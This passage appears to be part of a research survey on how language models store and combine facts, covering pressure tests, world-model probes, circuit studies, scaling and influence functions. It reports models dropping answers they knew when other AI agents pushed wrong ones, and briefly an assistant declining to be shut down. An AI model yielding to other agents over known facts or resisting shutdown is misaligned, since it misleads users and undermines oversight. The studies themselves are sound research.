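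Xu and colleagues used only main questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. They then showed the model a comment from another AI agent that pushed it towards a wrong answer, either by stating that answer or by discussing the wrong person or thing. The table compares accuracy for the 35% of facts with the lowest neighbour scores and the 35% with the highest. Before the comment, accuracy was above 99% in every group.

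| Model | Lowest neighbour scores | Highest neighbour scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.8% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-30B with written reasoning | 77.3% | 88.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.4% | 81.3% |

Facts with well-known neighbours held up better in all four models, as we would expect if connected facts support one another, but they were also more popular and easier. Median popularity on a ten-point scale was about 7 for facts with high scores and 4 for those with low scores. A model may have seen a popular fact so often that its answer holds up under pressure whether or not the fact is connected to anything.

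Xu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts that were new to it. After training on paraphrases of each fact, it answered 92.4% of the questions correctly, but only 30.9% under pressure. They trained another copy to keep its answers the same when other text came before the question, and it scored 93.0% without pressure and 60.6% with it. That text included unrelated web pages as well as passages about neighbouring facts, so the second copy had practised ignoring distractions. This practice may explain the improvement without any new connections between facts.

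Social pressure alone can greatly change a model's answers. In a pilot study, Qwen3-30B answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 attempts at each, but its accuracy on them fell to 33.8% when several other agents all gave the same wrong answer. One question asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, and the model switched from Marcelo Viana to Jacob Palis. Its weights had not changed, so it still had the fact but relied more on what the other agents had written.

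### Being right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably models perform tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. Its 544 prompts form families of four closely related tasks. The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. The highest consistency score was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

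Much of this drop would occur even if the variants made no difference, because a model that is right on 97% of independent tries will get four in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. According to Faisal, the variants may change the objects or the layout as well as the wording, so they are more than paraphrases.

The gap has little to do with stored facts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and many of the other tasks involve calculation or following instructions. Kelly and colleagues also built each family from a prompt that at least one model had already failed, so the exam isn't a typical sample of easy tasks. The results still matter to anyone who relies on a model to do the same job many times, because a high score on single tries can hide occasional failures.

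### Producing an answer and checking one

A model may produce an answer that it rejects when asked to check it, or accept an answer that it could not produce. Lin and colleagues' models often picked the right celebrity from a list but could rarely produce the name. The two tasks give a model different cues. To answer "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?", it has to recall Barrington from the film's title. To check "Did Daphne Barrington direct *A Journey Through Time*?", it can start from either the title or her name. A difference between the two results is therefore usually a sign of unreliable access to the fact.

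Models are poor at judging their own answers. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the confidence that models stated barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with scores between 0.490 and 0.542 on all six benchmarks. In one method that Zhao and colleagues examined, the model answers a question and then says whether its answer is correct. Changing the order of the options reversed this verdict on 29% to 37% of questions, depending on the model. But the new order often changed the answer as well, so the model may have been judging a different answer.

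Nevertheless, when Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3-30B to reconsider the answers it had given after a misleading comment, its accuracy on the facts with the lowest neighbour scores rose from 70.8% to 83.5%. The model could still retrieve many of the facts it had just got wrong, so in those cases the comment had only interfered with its answers.

Asking a model to check a claim can also give misleading results. The model may say "yes" to everything, as Villuri and colleagues' small model did. Some models also fail to distinguish a claim from its denial. Elazar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which masked models completed "Birds can …" and "Birds cannot …" the same way. Such a model seems to associate birds with flying rather than hold a fact that it could accept or reject.

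Slocum and colleagues' model applied a false law of gravity in physics problems but rejected it when criticising a text. Training had probably added the false law to the weights without removing the correct one. Poor access to stored knowledge does not easily explain the inconsistency on its own.

### Known in one language but not in another

Researchers have long used paraphrases to test models in several languages. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022), for instance, used the method of ParaRel. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) describes a test of four more recent models: Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B and Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers asked open questions in varied wordings and sampled ten answers at each of two levels of randomness. They converted the answers into English so that different spellings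 of a name would not count as different answers.

They then compared the languages in pairs. If P and Q are the shares of each answer in two languages, and M is the average of P and Q, the Jensen–Shannon distance is:

distance = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P / M)

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two languages have no answers in common. Suppose 80% of a model's English answers are Barrington and 20% are Verrill, and the shares are reversed in Bulgarian. The distance is then about 0.53. If each name made up half the answers in both languages, the distance would be 0, although two randomly chosen answers would match only half the time. The measure therefore separates differences between languages from random variation, though the small samples add some noise.

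All four models gave inconsistent answers across languages, and the researchers then studied German, Spanish and Bulgarian in more detail. *SWORD* (2026), which uses distorted facts from the database Wikidata, reports that models are also inconsistent across languages when rejecting false statements.

A model may answer a question correctly in English but incorrectly in Bulgarian for several reasons. It may process the Bulgarian question less accurately, or fail to connect a name in Cyrillic script with the English name it learned. It may also store the fact separately for each language. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers can change the fact in one language and see whether the answer changes in another.

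Qin and colleagues' edits usually failed to carry over to other languages, as expected if a model stores a fact separately for each language, whereas the claims in Slocum and colleagues' English documents did carry over. The failures may reflect the editing method more than how the model stored the original fact. The success with documents shows that a large model can use a newly learned claim in several languages without learning it again in each.

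Some of Blum and colleagues' small models formed a separate internal state for the same fact in each of two artificial languages, which is the best evidence that separate stores can arise. The same kind of network can also learn to share a fact between languages. Paraphrases have not yet been shown to divide a model's knowledge as languages can.

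## Do models contain structured representations of a subject?

A model's answers alone cannot show how it holds facts, so researchers also look for organised structure in its internal activity, often called a *world model*. Millière and Buckner define a world model minimally as a set of internal states whose relations mirror the relations between things in some domain, and on which the system's behaviour depends. A street map, for example, mirrors a city because places near each other in the city are also near each other on the map, but the map affects where someone goes only if they use it.

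Without the condition about use, the definition would be too easy to meet. A large network's activity consists of thousands of numbers at every step, and a determined researcher can nearly always find some pattern in them that corresponds to something outside the network.

### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers usually start looking for structured representations with a probe. For example, to test whether a model represents the grammatical number of a subject, as it must to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", they record the model's activity on many sentences and train a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones. Even if the probe succeeds on new sentences, the model may not use the information the probe detects when it predicts the verb.

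In an experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at choosing the verb form, so the model must have been using that information. Changing a model's internal activity can also help explain a mistake. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can check whether the probe reads "plural", then shift the activity towards "singular" and see whether the verb changes. If it does, the model had probably misrepresented the subject.

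The best-known world model of this kind is in Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on transcripts of the board game Othello. The transcripts list only the players' moves, but probes could read the state of the board from the network's activity. When researchers changed that activity to represent one disc as flipped, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. It had evidently been using this internal board to predict moves.

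Without such a test, a probe can easily pick up the wrong property. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) tested popular ways of training probes to tell true statements from false ones. According to Millière and Buckner, the probes did worse than chance on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. They may have learned a property that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

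Later probes do better. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that two directions in a model's activity separate true from false statements. One direction, g, works for all statements, while the other, p, reverses when a statement contains a negation. Leaving out what depends on the topic:

activity ≈ truth × (g + form × p)

Here truth is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and form is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the combined direction g + p. The activity for a true negated statement is g − p, so if g and p are at right angles, its score is |g|² − |p|². When p is longer than g, the score is negative and the probe classifies the true statement as false. Probes trained on both kinds of statement can isolate g, and such probes generalised to negations and new topics.

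Even if a probe detects truth accurately, the model may not act on what the probe detects, as Slocum and colleagues' results with prompted claims illustrate.

### Maps from names and from links

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on the internal activations of Llama 2 models as they processed names. The probes could estimate the latitude and longitude of places and the year of death of historical figures. They also worked on names they had not been trained on, so the activations must roughly reflect where places are and when people lived. This goes beyond storing each fact separately, since separate entries for Paris and Brussels would not need to be arranged by distance. But it is mainly evidence that the information is present, and a model could have such a map without using it when asked which of two cities is further north.

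*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh et al., 2025) examines how a global arrangement can arise from local facts. Models memorised the individual links in star-shaped networks, where several long arms of points extend from a centre. They then had to give the route from the centre to the tip of an arm. The first step is the hardest, because the model must pick the right arm, and a long chain of links separates that arm's first point from its tip.

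The models learned to choose the correct arm even for tips whose routes they had not practised. Points on the same arm had similar internal states, even when no link joined them directly, so a long chain of lookups had become a single comparison. Storing only the local links would have been enough to memorise the training data, and the researchers found no simple explanation for why the models learned more than that. The result shows that models can combine separately stated facts into a larger structure, although most collections of facts are much less regular than a star.

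### A taxi's map of Manhattan

Researchers can test much more precisely whether a network uses a map if they know the true map and train the network to navigate. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NW, E". The networks learned to predict the next turn, and almost all their predictions were legal.

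Legal turns are weak evidence of a map, as a simple game illustrates. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared whole continuations of a route, using two tests:

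- *Compression*: two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. Any difference is an error.
- *Distinction*: two routes that reach different intersections, or have different destinations, should allow different continuations. *Recall* is the share of the true differences that the network reproduces, and *precision* is the share of the network's differences that are real.

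The networks differed only modestly on older tests but greatly on these:

| Routes used in training | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. This map contained streets with physically impossible directions and others that would have to be flyovers. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional errors could not explain these flaws.

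Detours also led the networks to produce invalid routes. When the researchers replaced 10% of the shortest-route network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, only 6% of its routes remained valid. The random-walk network did much better, but when 75% of its turns were replaced, only about half of its routes were valid. The researchers concluded that the networks had not come close to recovering the street map.

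Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's internal activity and found an accurate map after all. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activity with at least 90% accuracy. They then tested whether the network used this information by "teleporting" the taxi. They took two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the destination but in different directions. While the taxi was at X, they changed the network's state h:

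h → h + 1.5u(T) − 1.5u(X)

Here u(T) and u(X) are the directions in the network's activity that stand for the two intersections. If the network uses this information, it should now make the move that leads from T to the destination. It did so in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 0% without the change and 8% when the researchers inserted random intersections.

The network also represented the streets, though less clearly. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection and gave the network a move, the correct next intersection became the most active for 76.6% of the streets. The network had a separate "compass" pointing to the destination. Without it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

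Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors that made the network's routes imply such a strange map to the way the network locates itself. It represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activity, so their representations overlap. The signal for the current intersection weakens when the taxi is on a long route and still far from its destination, a situation that was rare in training. Another intersection can then become the most active, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position. Many of these mix-ups are harmless because the intersections with the most similar representations tend to have the same legal turns.

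The network seems to have done poorly on the compression test because of this weakness, not because it lacked a map. In all 146 pairs of routes that the researchers inspected, the network located both routes at the correct shared intersection, even though 94 pairs failed the test. Strengthening the signal for the true position throughout a route raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. The compression score was still well below perfect, so either the repair was incomplete or the network has other problems.

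However, Vafa and colleagues' conclusion largely stands for the networks trained on shortest routes, in which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of the intersections. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. A network trained on artificial games recognised when different openings led to the same board, but one trained on championship games usually did not. Expert players choose only a few of the legal moves, just as drivers who take the shortest route use only some of the possible turns. Ordinary writing is selective too, so language models may learn an uneven structure from it.

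Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough information to determine the seating. But its compression score was only 0.21, because it often allowed different continuations after two sets of clues that left the same seatings possible. The taxi results suggest caution in interpreting this score, which comes from behaviour alone and might reflect a failure to apply a representation that GPT-4 had.

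### Good predictions without one general rule

A network may use a world model without having a general rule for computing it. Later research on Othello-GPT, which Millière and Buckner summarise, suggests that the network calculates the board with a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a limited set of situations, some of which conflict. The network adds up their results to reach a prediction that is usually right. Its process for updating its internal board is therefore fragmented, whereas a person who knows how Othello works applies one rule about capturing discs to every square.

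Vafa, Chang and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), looked for a general rule in physics. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in many simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions accurately. According to Newton, the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

If the transformer had learned something equivalent to this law, a little further training should have enabled it to predict the forces as well. It predicted them poorly, and the formulas that best fitted its predictions differed from Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Orbits can be predicted accurately without the law, since Kepler described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them. But learning only the shape of orbits gives a model little help in predicting forces.

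In their comparison of image networks, Kumar and colleagues call the conventionally trained network's representation not only fractured but also *entangled*, meaning that parts of the picture that should be independent affect each other. In the skull network from Picbreeder, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close one eye. In the conventionally trained network, a similar change tended to distort several parts of the skull at once. The *fractured entangled representation hypothesis* is that large models trained in the usual way have the same defects.

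The taxi network fits part of this description, since the overlap between intersections caused some of its errors. But the overlap was also partly organised in a way that limited the damage. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires a measure of how much the disorder harms a network, which the pictures alone don't provide.

### One concept or several copies?

Some representations in language models unite many descriptions of the same thing. Beckmann and Queloz describe a *feature* for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that stands for a concept. This one is active when the input mentions the bridge in different languages, describes it without naming it, or includes a picture of it. When researchers turned the feature up to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude's answer was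 that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affects the model's output, but such an extreme setting is weak evidence of how the model normally uses it.

A single label can also cover several representations. Queloz and Beckmann describe how Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They trained a substitute network whose units were easier to interpret and calculated how strongly each unit influenced the others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". This is a two-hop question with Texas as the bridge entity. The researchers used the label "Texas" for a group of related features with similar effects.

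Claude also linked Dallas directly to Austin, without the intermediate step of Texas, much as a model might associate the song *Imagine* with Yoko Ono. Both the chain of facts and this simple association contributed to the answer, and someone who saw only the answer could not have separated them. Whether Claude "really" combined the facts has no simple yes-or-no answer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of more recent Claude models, tests whether different kinds of question draw on the same representation. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers looked for the direction in its activity that makes the model more likely to say the word, now or later. They began by measuring how a small change in the state h at one layer affects the final state, averaged over a thousand texts:

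J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

Combining J with the step that converts final states into words gives one direction for each word. The researchers swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read questions about France. With this same swap, the model answered three separate questions with China's capital, language and continent. Another prompt asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, without naming the animal. Swapping the directions for "spider" and "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6, although the prompt didn't mention ants either.

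The method worked less consistently across a wider set of questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap made the appropriate new answer the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in this format. The model may have been using another representation, or the method may not have found the right direction.

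These swaps show that a model can use the same representation of a *subject* to answer several kinds of question, but not that it stores the facts about that subject as a single unit. It could have separate entries for France's capital, language and continent, and look up each one with the same key. Replacing that key with China's would change all three answers but wouldn't show how the entries are related.

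The shared format also extends across languages. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big". Replacing the English directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". If the model had worked out the answer in a separate Chinese store, changing the English directions should not have affected it this way.

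But the model does not use this format for everything. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The model therefore represented the passage's language in at least two forms, and changing one did not change the other.

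The researchers also suppressed the most active directions of this kind throughout the middle layers. The strongest suppression reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects. Sonnet 4.5's score on TriviaQA, where a model must produce facts itself, fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The shared format therefore seems to matter most when a model has to produce or combine facts. Balesni and colleagues' models may have failed to combine invented facts because they lacked this format, which lets a bridge entity serve as the starting point for another lookup. The Claude experiments alone are not enough to show this, because they used familiar facts from ordinary training.

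### One adding mechanism for numbers and months

Arithmetic is a clear case of one mechanism serving several subjects. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It does not start at August and move six places around a circle, even though earlier work had shown that models represent the months in a circle.

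The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one part of layer 18, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. They represent a sum n by its position on several circles, each with its own period T:

position on the circle = 2πn / T

On a circle with a period of 5, 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19. A circle with a period of 20 separates these numbers. The model uses periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 12 for months or 7 for weekdays.

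Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by copying internal states between questions. When they copied the relevant part of the state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the state for "six months after August" into an addition problem, it tended to answer "14". They also copied states from months questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October". In 63% of these cases, the model then gave the right sum (30 in this example), so it had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

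The model does represent the months in a circle, and a probe easily finds this circle when the model reads "August". But at the position where the model works out the answer, the circle appears only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition in layer 18. From the probe's results alone, someone could easily have concluded that the model counts round the circle.

Other models add in a more piecemeal way. According to Queloz and Beckmann, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two routes to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the sum is around 92, and the other determines that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. Neither route could produce the answer alone, so they are parts of one method rather than redundant methods.

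### Many circuits for one task

Researchers who find a set of components behind an ability often call it *the* circuit for that ability. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an ability has only one circuit. They gave GPT-2 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". They used an algorithm to find a small set of connections that could do the task with all the others switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

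Both searches found circuits that got every example right. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they had only 96 in common. The usual measure of overlap divides the shared connections by all those in either circuit:

overlap = 96 / 2,351 ≈ 4.1%

This is close to what chance would produce. Further searches brought the number of circuits to 20, and the overlap among all of them shrank as more were found. One circuit needed only three connections, but none was essential, because the researchers could exclude any one and still find another circuit that worked.

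GPT-2 may not normally run 20 separate mechanisms side by side. The algorithm rewards any set of connections that completes the task, so it could build a working circuit from parts that usually do something else. The circuits also can't simply replace one another. With the first circuit's connections switched off and all the others left on, GPT-2 chose the right name only 46% of the time, which is about chance, even though nearly all of the second circuit was still there. Either the few connections the two circuits share are disproportionately important, or the rest of the network interferes. The experiment does show that finding one sufficient circuit doesn't mean it is the only one.

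How much two circuits overlap also depends on the size of the parts compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks, such as addition and logic. With one method, the large components for any two tasks overlapped by 62% to 100% in Google's Gemma 2 models. Across all the models in the study, the overlap between individual neurons was never above 12%. Two tasks can therefore use the same layers but largely different neurons within them.

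Chen and colleagues' task uses names from the prompt, so it doesn't directly test stored facts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a model recalls a stored fact by adding together the contributions of several independent mechanisms. Editing one mechanism may therefore leave the others unchanged.

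## Does knowledge become more connected as models grow?

GPT-2, whose circuits Chen and colleagues counted, is tiny by current standards. A model of that size might hold its facts in fragments that a larger one would join up. Researchers who say that a model has grown, or "scaled", can mean any of four changes:

- *Parameters*: the model has more weights.
- *Training data*: pretraining uses more text, or more varied text.
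- *Later training*: the developers do more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning after pretraining.
- *Reasoning at answer time*: the model writes more before it answers.

Developers usually make several of these changes together. For example, Gemini 3 Pro did far better than GPT-4 on the two-hop questions in the January 2026 test. But the two models probably differ in parameters, data and later training, and nobody outside the companies can tell which difference mattered most.

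### How coverage can pass for integration

More training data can raise a model's scores on every test of connected knowledge without making its knowledge more connected. A larger dataset contains more facts stated in both directions, in more wordings, and already combined with other facts, so a model trained on it can answer more questions by repeating statements from the data.

Let *coverage*, c, be the share of test questions whose answers the training text states in the form that the question needs. If a is the model's accuracy on those questions and u its accuracy on the rest, then:

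score = c × a + (1 − c) × u

Only u measures integration. Suppose two text collections, one small and one large, name the director before the film for the same 1,000 films, and a test asks for the director of each film. The small collection also states 200 of these facts with the film first, and the large one states 700 that way. For simplicity, assume every model correctly answers all the covered questions, meaning those whose facts also appear with the film first.

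| Model | Training text | Covered questions right | Uncovered questions right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 200 of 200 | 0 of 800 | 20% |
| B | Large | 700 of 700 | 0 of 300 | 70% |
| C | Small | 200 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 60% |

Model B has the best score but cannot reverse any facts, while Model C can reverse half of the facts it learned in only one order. With real facts and a commercial model, researchers do not know what the training text covered, so they can see only the last column.

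Coverage should grow more slowly for combinations of facts than for single facts, because there are more combinations. If 1,000 people each have five relations to others in the group, there are 5,000 single facts but 25,000 two-hop questions. So as the text grows, we would expect recall of single facts to improve well before two-hop answers do, even if u stayed at zero.

This fits what Calderon and colleagues found when they compared models. Larger models had encoded more facts but still often failed to recall them, especially when the question was reversed or the fact was little known and so mentioned in fewer texts. Little-known facts may also leave a weaker trace in the weights, so the pattern doesn't prove that coverage is the cause.

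### Reversals and edits

Experiments with invented facts avoid this problem. In Berglund and colleagues' reverse questions, coverage was zero, so the score was equal to u. In GPT-3 models, u stayed near zero from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, a 500-fold increase. In their test with instructions, Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters all showed the same gap between the two orders.

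These models learned the facts by fine-tuning, so the result does not show whether more parameters would help with facts learned in pretraining. Kitouni and colleagues think scale cannot solve a problem caused by next-token training. They expect fine-tuning on specialised facts to give mixed results unless the training text already covers the question, with the tokens in the right order.

Larger models handled the ripple effects of edits better. Cohen and colleagues applied the editing method ROME to six models with 345 million to 20 billion parameters, and average accuracy rose with size, though unevenly. For edits to random entities, accuracy was 48.8% in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), 48.7% in LLaMA (7 billion) and 58.3% in GPT-NeoX (20 billion).

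Each model was tested only on facts it already had, which partly controls for coverage but also means that the models were given different questions. For recent facts, 29% of the questions were usable with GPT-2 XL and 45% with GPT-NeoX. The models also came from several developers, so they differed in more than size.

When the researchers put the new fact in the prompt instead, size mattered much less. LLaMA matched or beat the much larger GPT-3 on recent and popular facts. One reason is that GPT-3 declined to answer more often. In a sample of 100 questions about logical consequences, it declined 49% of the time, compared with 28% for LLaMA. How often a model answers can therefore affect such a comparison as much as its ability to draw the conclusion.

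### Finding the bridge and using it

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) measured how three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 handle the two steps of a two-hop question, which are finding the bridge and using it. In one prompt, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge is Stevie Wonder, and using it means recalling his mother.

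To see whether a model found the bridge, they estimated from its internal state how strongly it was recalling Wonder's name. They then checked whether this recall was stronger than when the prompt mentioned "Thriller", which has a different singer. To see whether the model used the bridge, they shifted its internal state h slightly in the direction that most increases the recall r:

h → h + α∇r(h)

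If the model uses what it recalls, its answer should become more like its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance is 50% for both measures, and the percentages below come from whichever layer gave the clearest result.

| | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the bridge rose | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Stronger recall made the answer more consistent | 64% | 65% | 61% |
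| Question types with strong evidence of finding the bridge (of 52) | 18 | 25 | 34 |
| Question types with strong evidence of using it (of 52) | 10 | 7 | 5 |

The larger models were better at finding the bridge but no better at using it. The method follows only one possible route through a single layer, so it may miss other ways the models combine facts.

Yang and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding by Press and colleagues that the compositionality gap does not shrink as models grow. Suppose a small model knows both facts for 200 questions and answers 80 of them correctly, while a large one knows both facts for 500 and answers 200 correctly. The large model gives two and a half times as many right answers because it has more facts to combine, but it is no better at combining them, since the gap is 60% for both models.

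*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) found a similar pattern when it compared 41 models on questions chosen to rule out shortcuts. Within each family, larger models answered only slightly more questions, and the best score overall was 8.4%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% in the January test. That test used different questions, but the difference in scores is too large to dismiss, so something about newer models has helped.

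Karmim and colleagues controlled the training text and found that model size had no effect. For people whose facts never appeared in combination, models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters recalled 93–94% of single facts but answered 1% of two-hop questions. They argue that no number of parameters can supply a missing training signal, but their largest model is too small to establish that.

### More parameters, same facts

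A more direct way to isolate the effect of parameter count is to keep the facts the same and change only the model. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this with artificial collections of facts that follow logical rules, for example that a father's father is a grandfather, and with 310,116 real facts from the database Freebase. They trained models on single facts, then tested whether the models could pick each missing fact from ten options. In the artificial collections, the missing facts were not in the training data but followed from facts that were, so coverage was zero and success required inference.

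Larger models always fitted the training facts better. After long training, however, error on the missing facts fell with model size up to a point, then rose. Adding facts to the training data raised both the best achievable accuracy and the size of the smallest model that could reach it. Increasing model size further did not improve accuracy.

Wang and colleagues estimate that a model of the best size can reason over at most about 0.008 bits of information per parameter, far less than models can memorise. At that rate, such a model with a billion parameters could reason over at most about 8 million bits, or one megabyte.

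The rise on the right side of the U-shaped curve comes from training models for much longer than usual, and a larger model can match the best result if training stops earlier. The pattern was also noisier when the facts were ordinary sentences instead of strings of numbers. The study is therefore not evidence that large language models reason worse than small ones. It does show that data can still limit inference when the number of parameters no longer does.

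Models can also struggle to combine facts that are given to them. Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* includes a two-hop test about birth years that supplies the facts in the prompt, so it measures the use of knowledge in context, not stored knowledge. The models had 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same trillion tokens in the same order. Accuracy on MMLU, a widely used exam of knowledge and problem solving, rose from 44.5% for the smallest standard transformer to 60.6% for the largest. On the two-hop question, the models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters scored within five points of guessing, and only the transformers with 8 billion did better.

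All the models could repeat a birth year stated in the prompt with at least 99% accuracy, so what they struggled with was following the link from one person to another. Exam scores can evidently rise a lot before models gain this ability, although more capable models such as Claude Opus 4.5 have it.

Allen-Zhu tested the models after pretraining alone, and doubts that later training is a good time to add such a skill. In earlier experiments, fine-tuning taught a model to correct its own mistakes in mathematics only when it lasted about as long as pretraining. Allen-Zhu also cites evidence that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens reasoning that a model can already do, although long training can extend that reasoning. Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of reasoning early in pretraining, while the model is still learning facts.

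### More abstract, but still one-directional

Test scores do not reveal which training texts lie behind an answer. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated this for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The *influence* of a text on an answer is the change in the answer's log-probability, f, that we would expect if training gave the text slightly more weight:

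influence = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

Here L is the model's error on the text, and the two gradients show how f and L respond to small changes in the weights. The matrix H describes how sharply the total training error curves in each direction. A text has a large positive influence if reducing the error on it would also make the answer more probable.

The most influential texts became more abstractly related to the answer as models grew. One question was how many hair clips Natalia sold in two months. A highly influential text for the model with 810 million parameters was a legal document about clips on a lift cable, while one for the model with 52 billion was a passage that worked through a sum about numbers of friends. When an assistant declined to be shut down, the small model's top texts only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with its reply. The large model's top texts included a scene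 in which a spaceship's computer is reluctant to part from its crew.

For simple facts, abstraction had less room to increase, because the model only needed a text that stated the fact. When the prompt was about how economists measure inflation, the influential texts for even the small model often contained the answer, the Consumer Price Index.

The larger models were still sensitive to word order. Grosse and colleagues wrote sentences about an invented country and measured their influence on "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Rewordings had a strong influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the words about the presidency made no further difference. The remaining influence seems to have come from the name alone.

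Translation showed the same effect at every model size. In one example with the largest model, English text followed by its Mandarin translation had an influence of 0.116 on another translation into Mandarin. Swapping the order reduced the influence to 0.030, not much above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. A model can therefore learn from texts that share only a theme with its answer, but learn very little from a sentence that states the same fact in the reverse order.

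Influence functions describe small changes around the final weights, so they could miss a way of generalising that develops gradually during training. Grosse and colleagues also searched only part of the training text. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of small GPT-2 models, likewise found that influences became more abstract with scale for some grammatical patterns, such as the use of "herself". But it warns that the influences on a particular fact are hard to isolate.

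### Steadier answers

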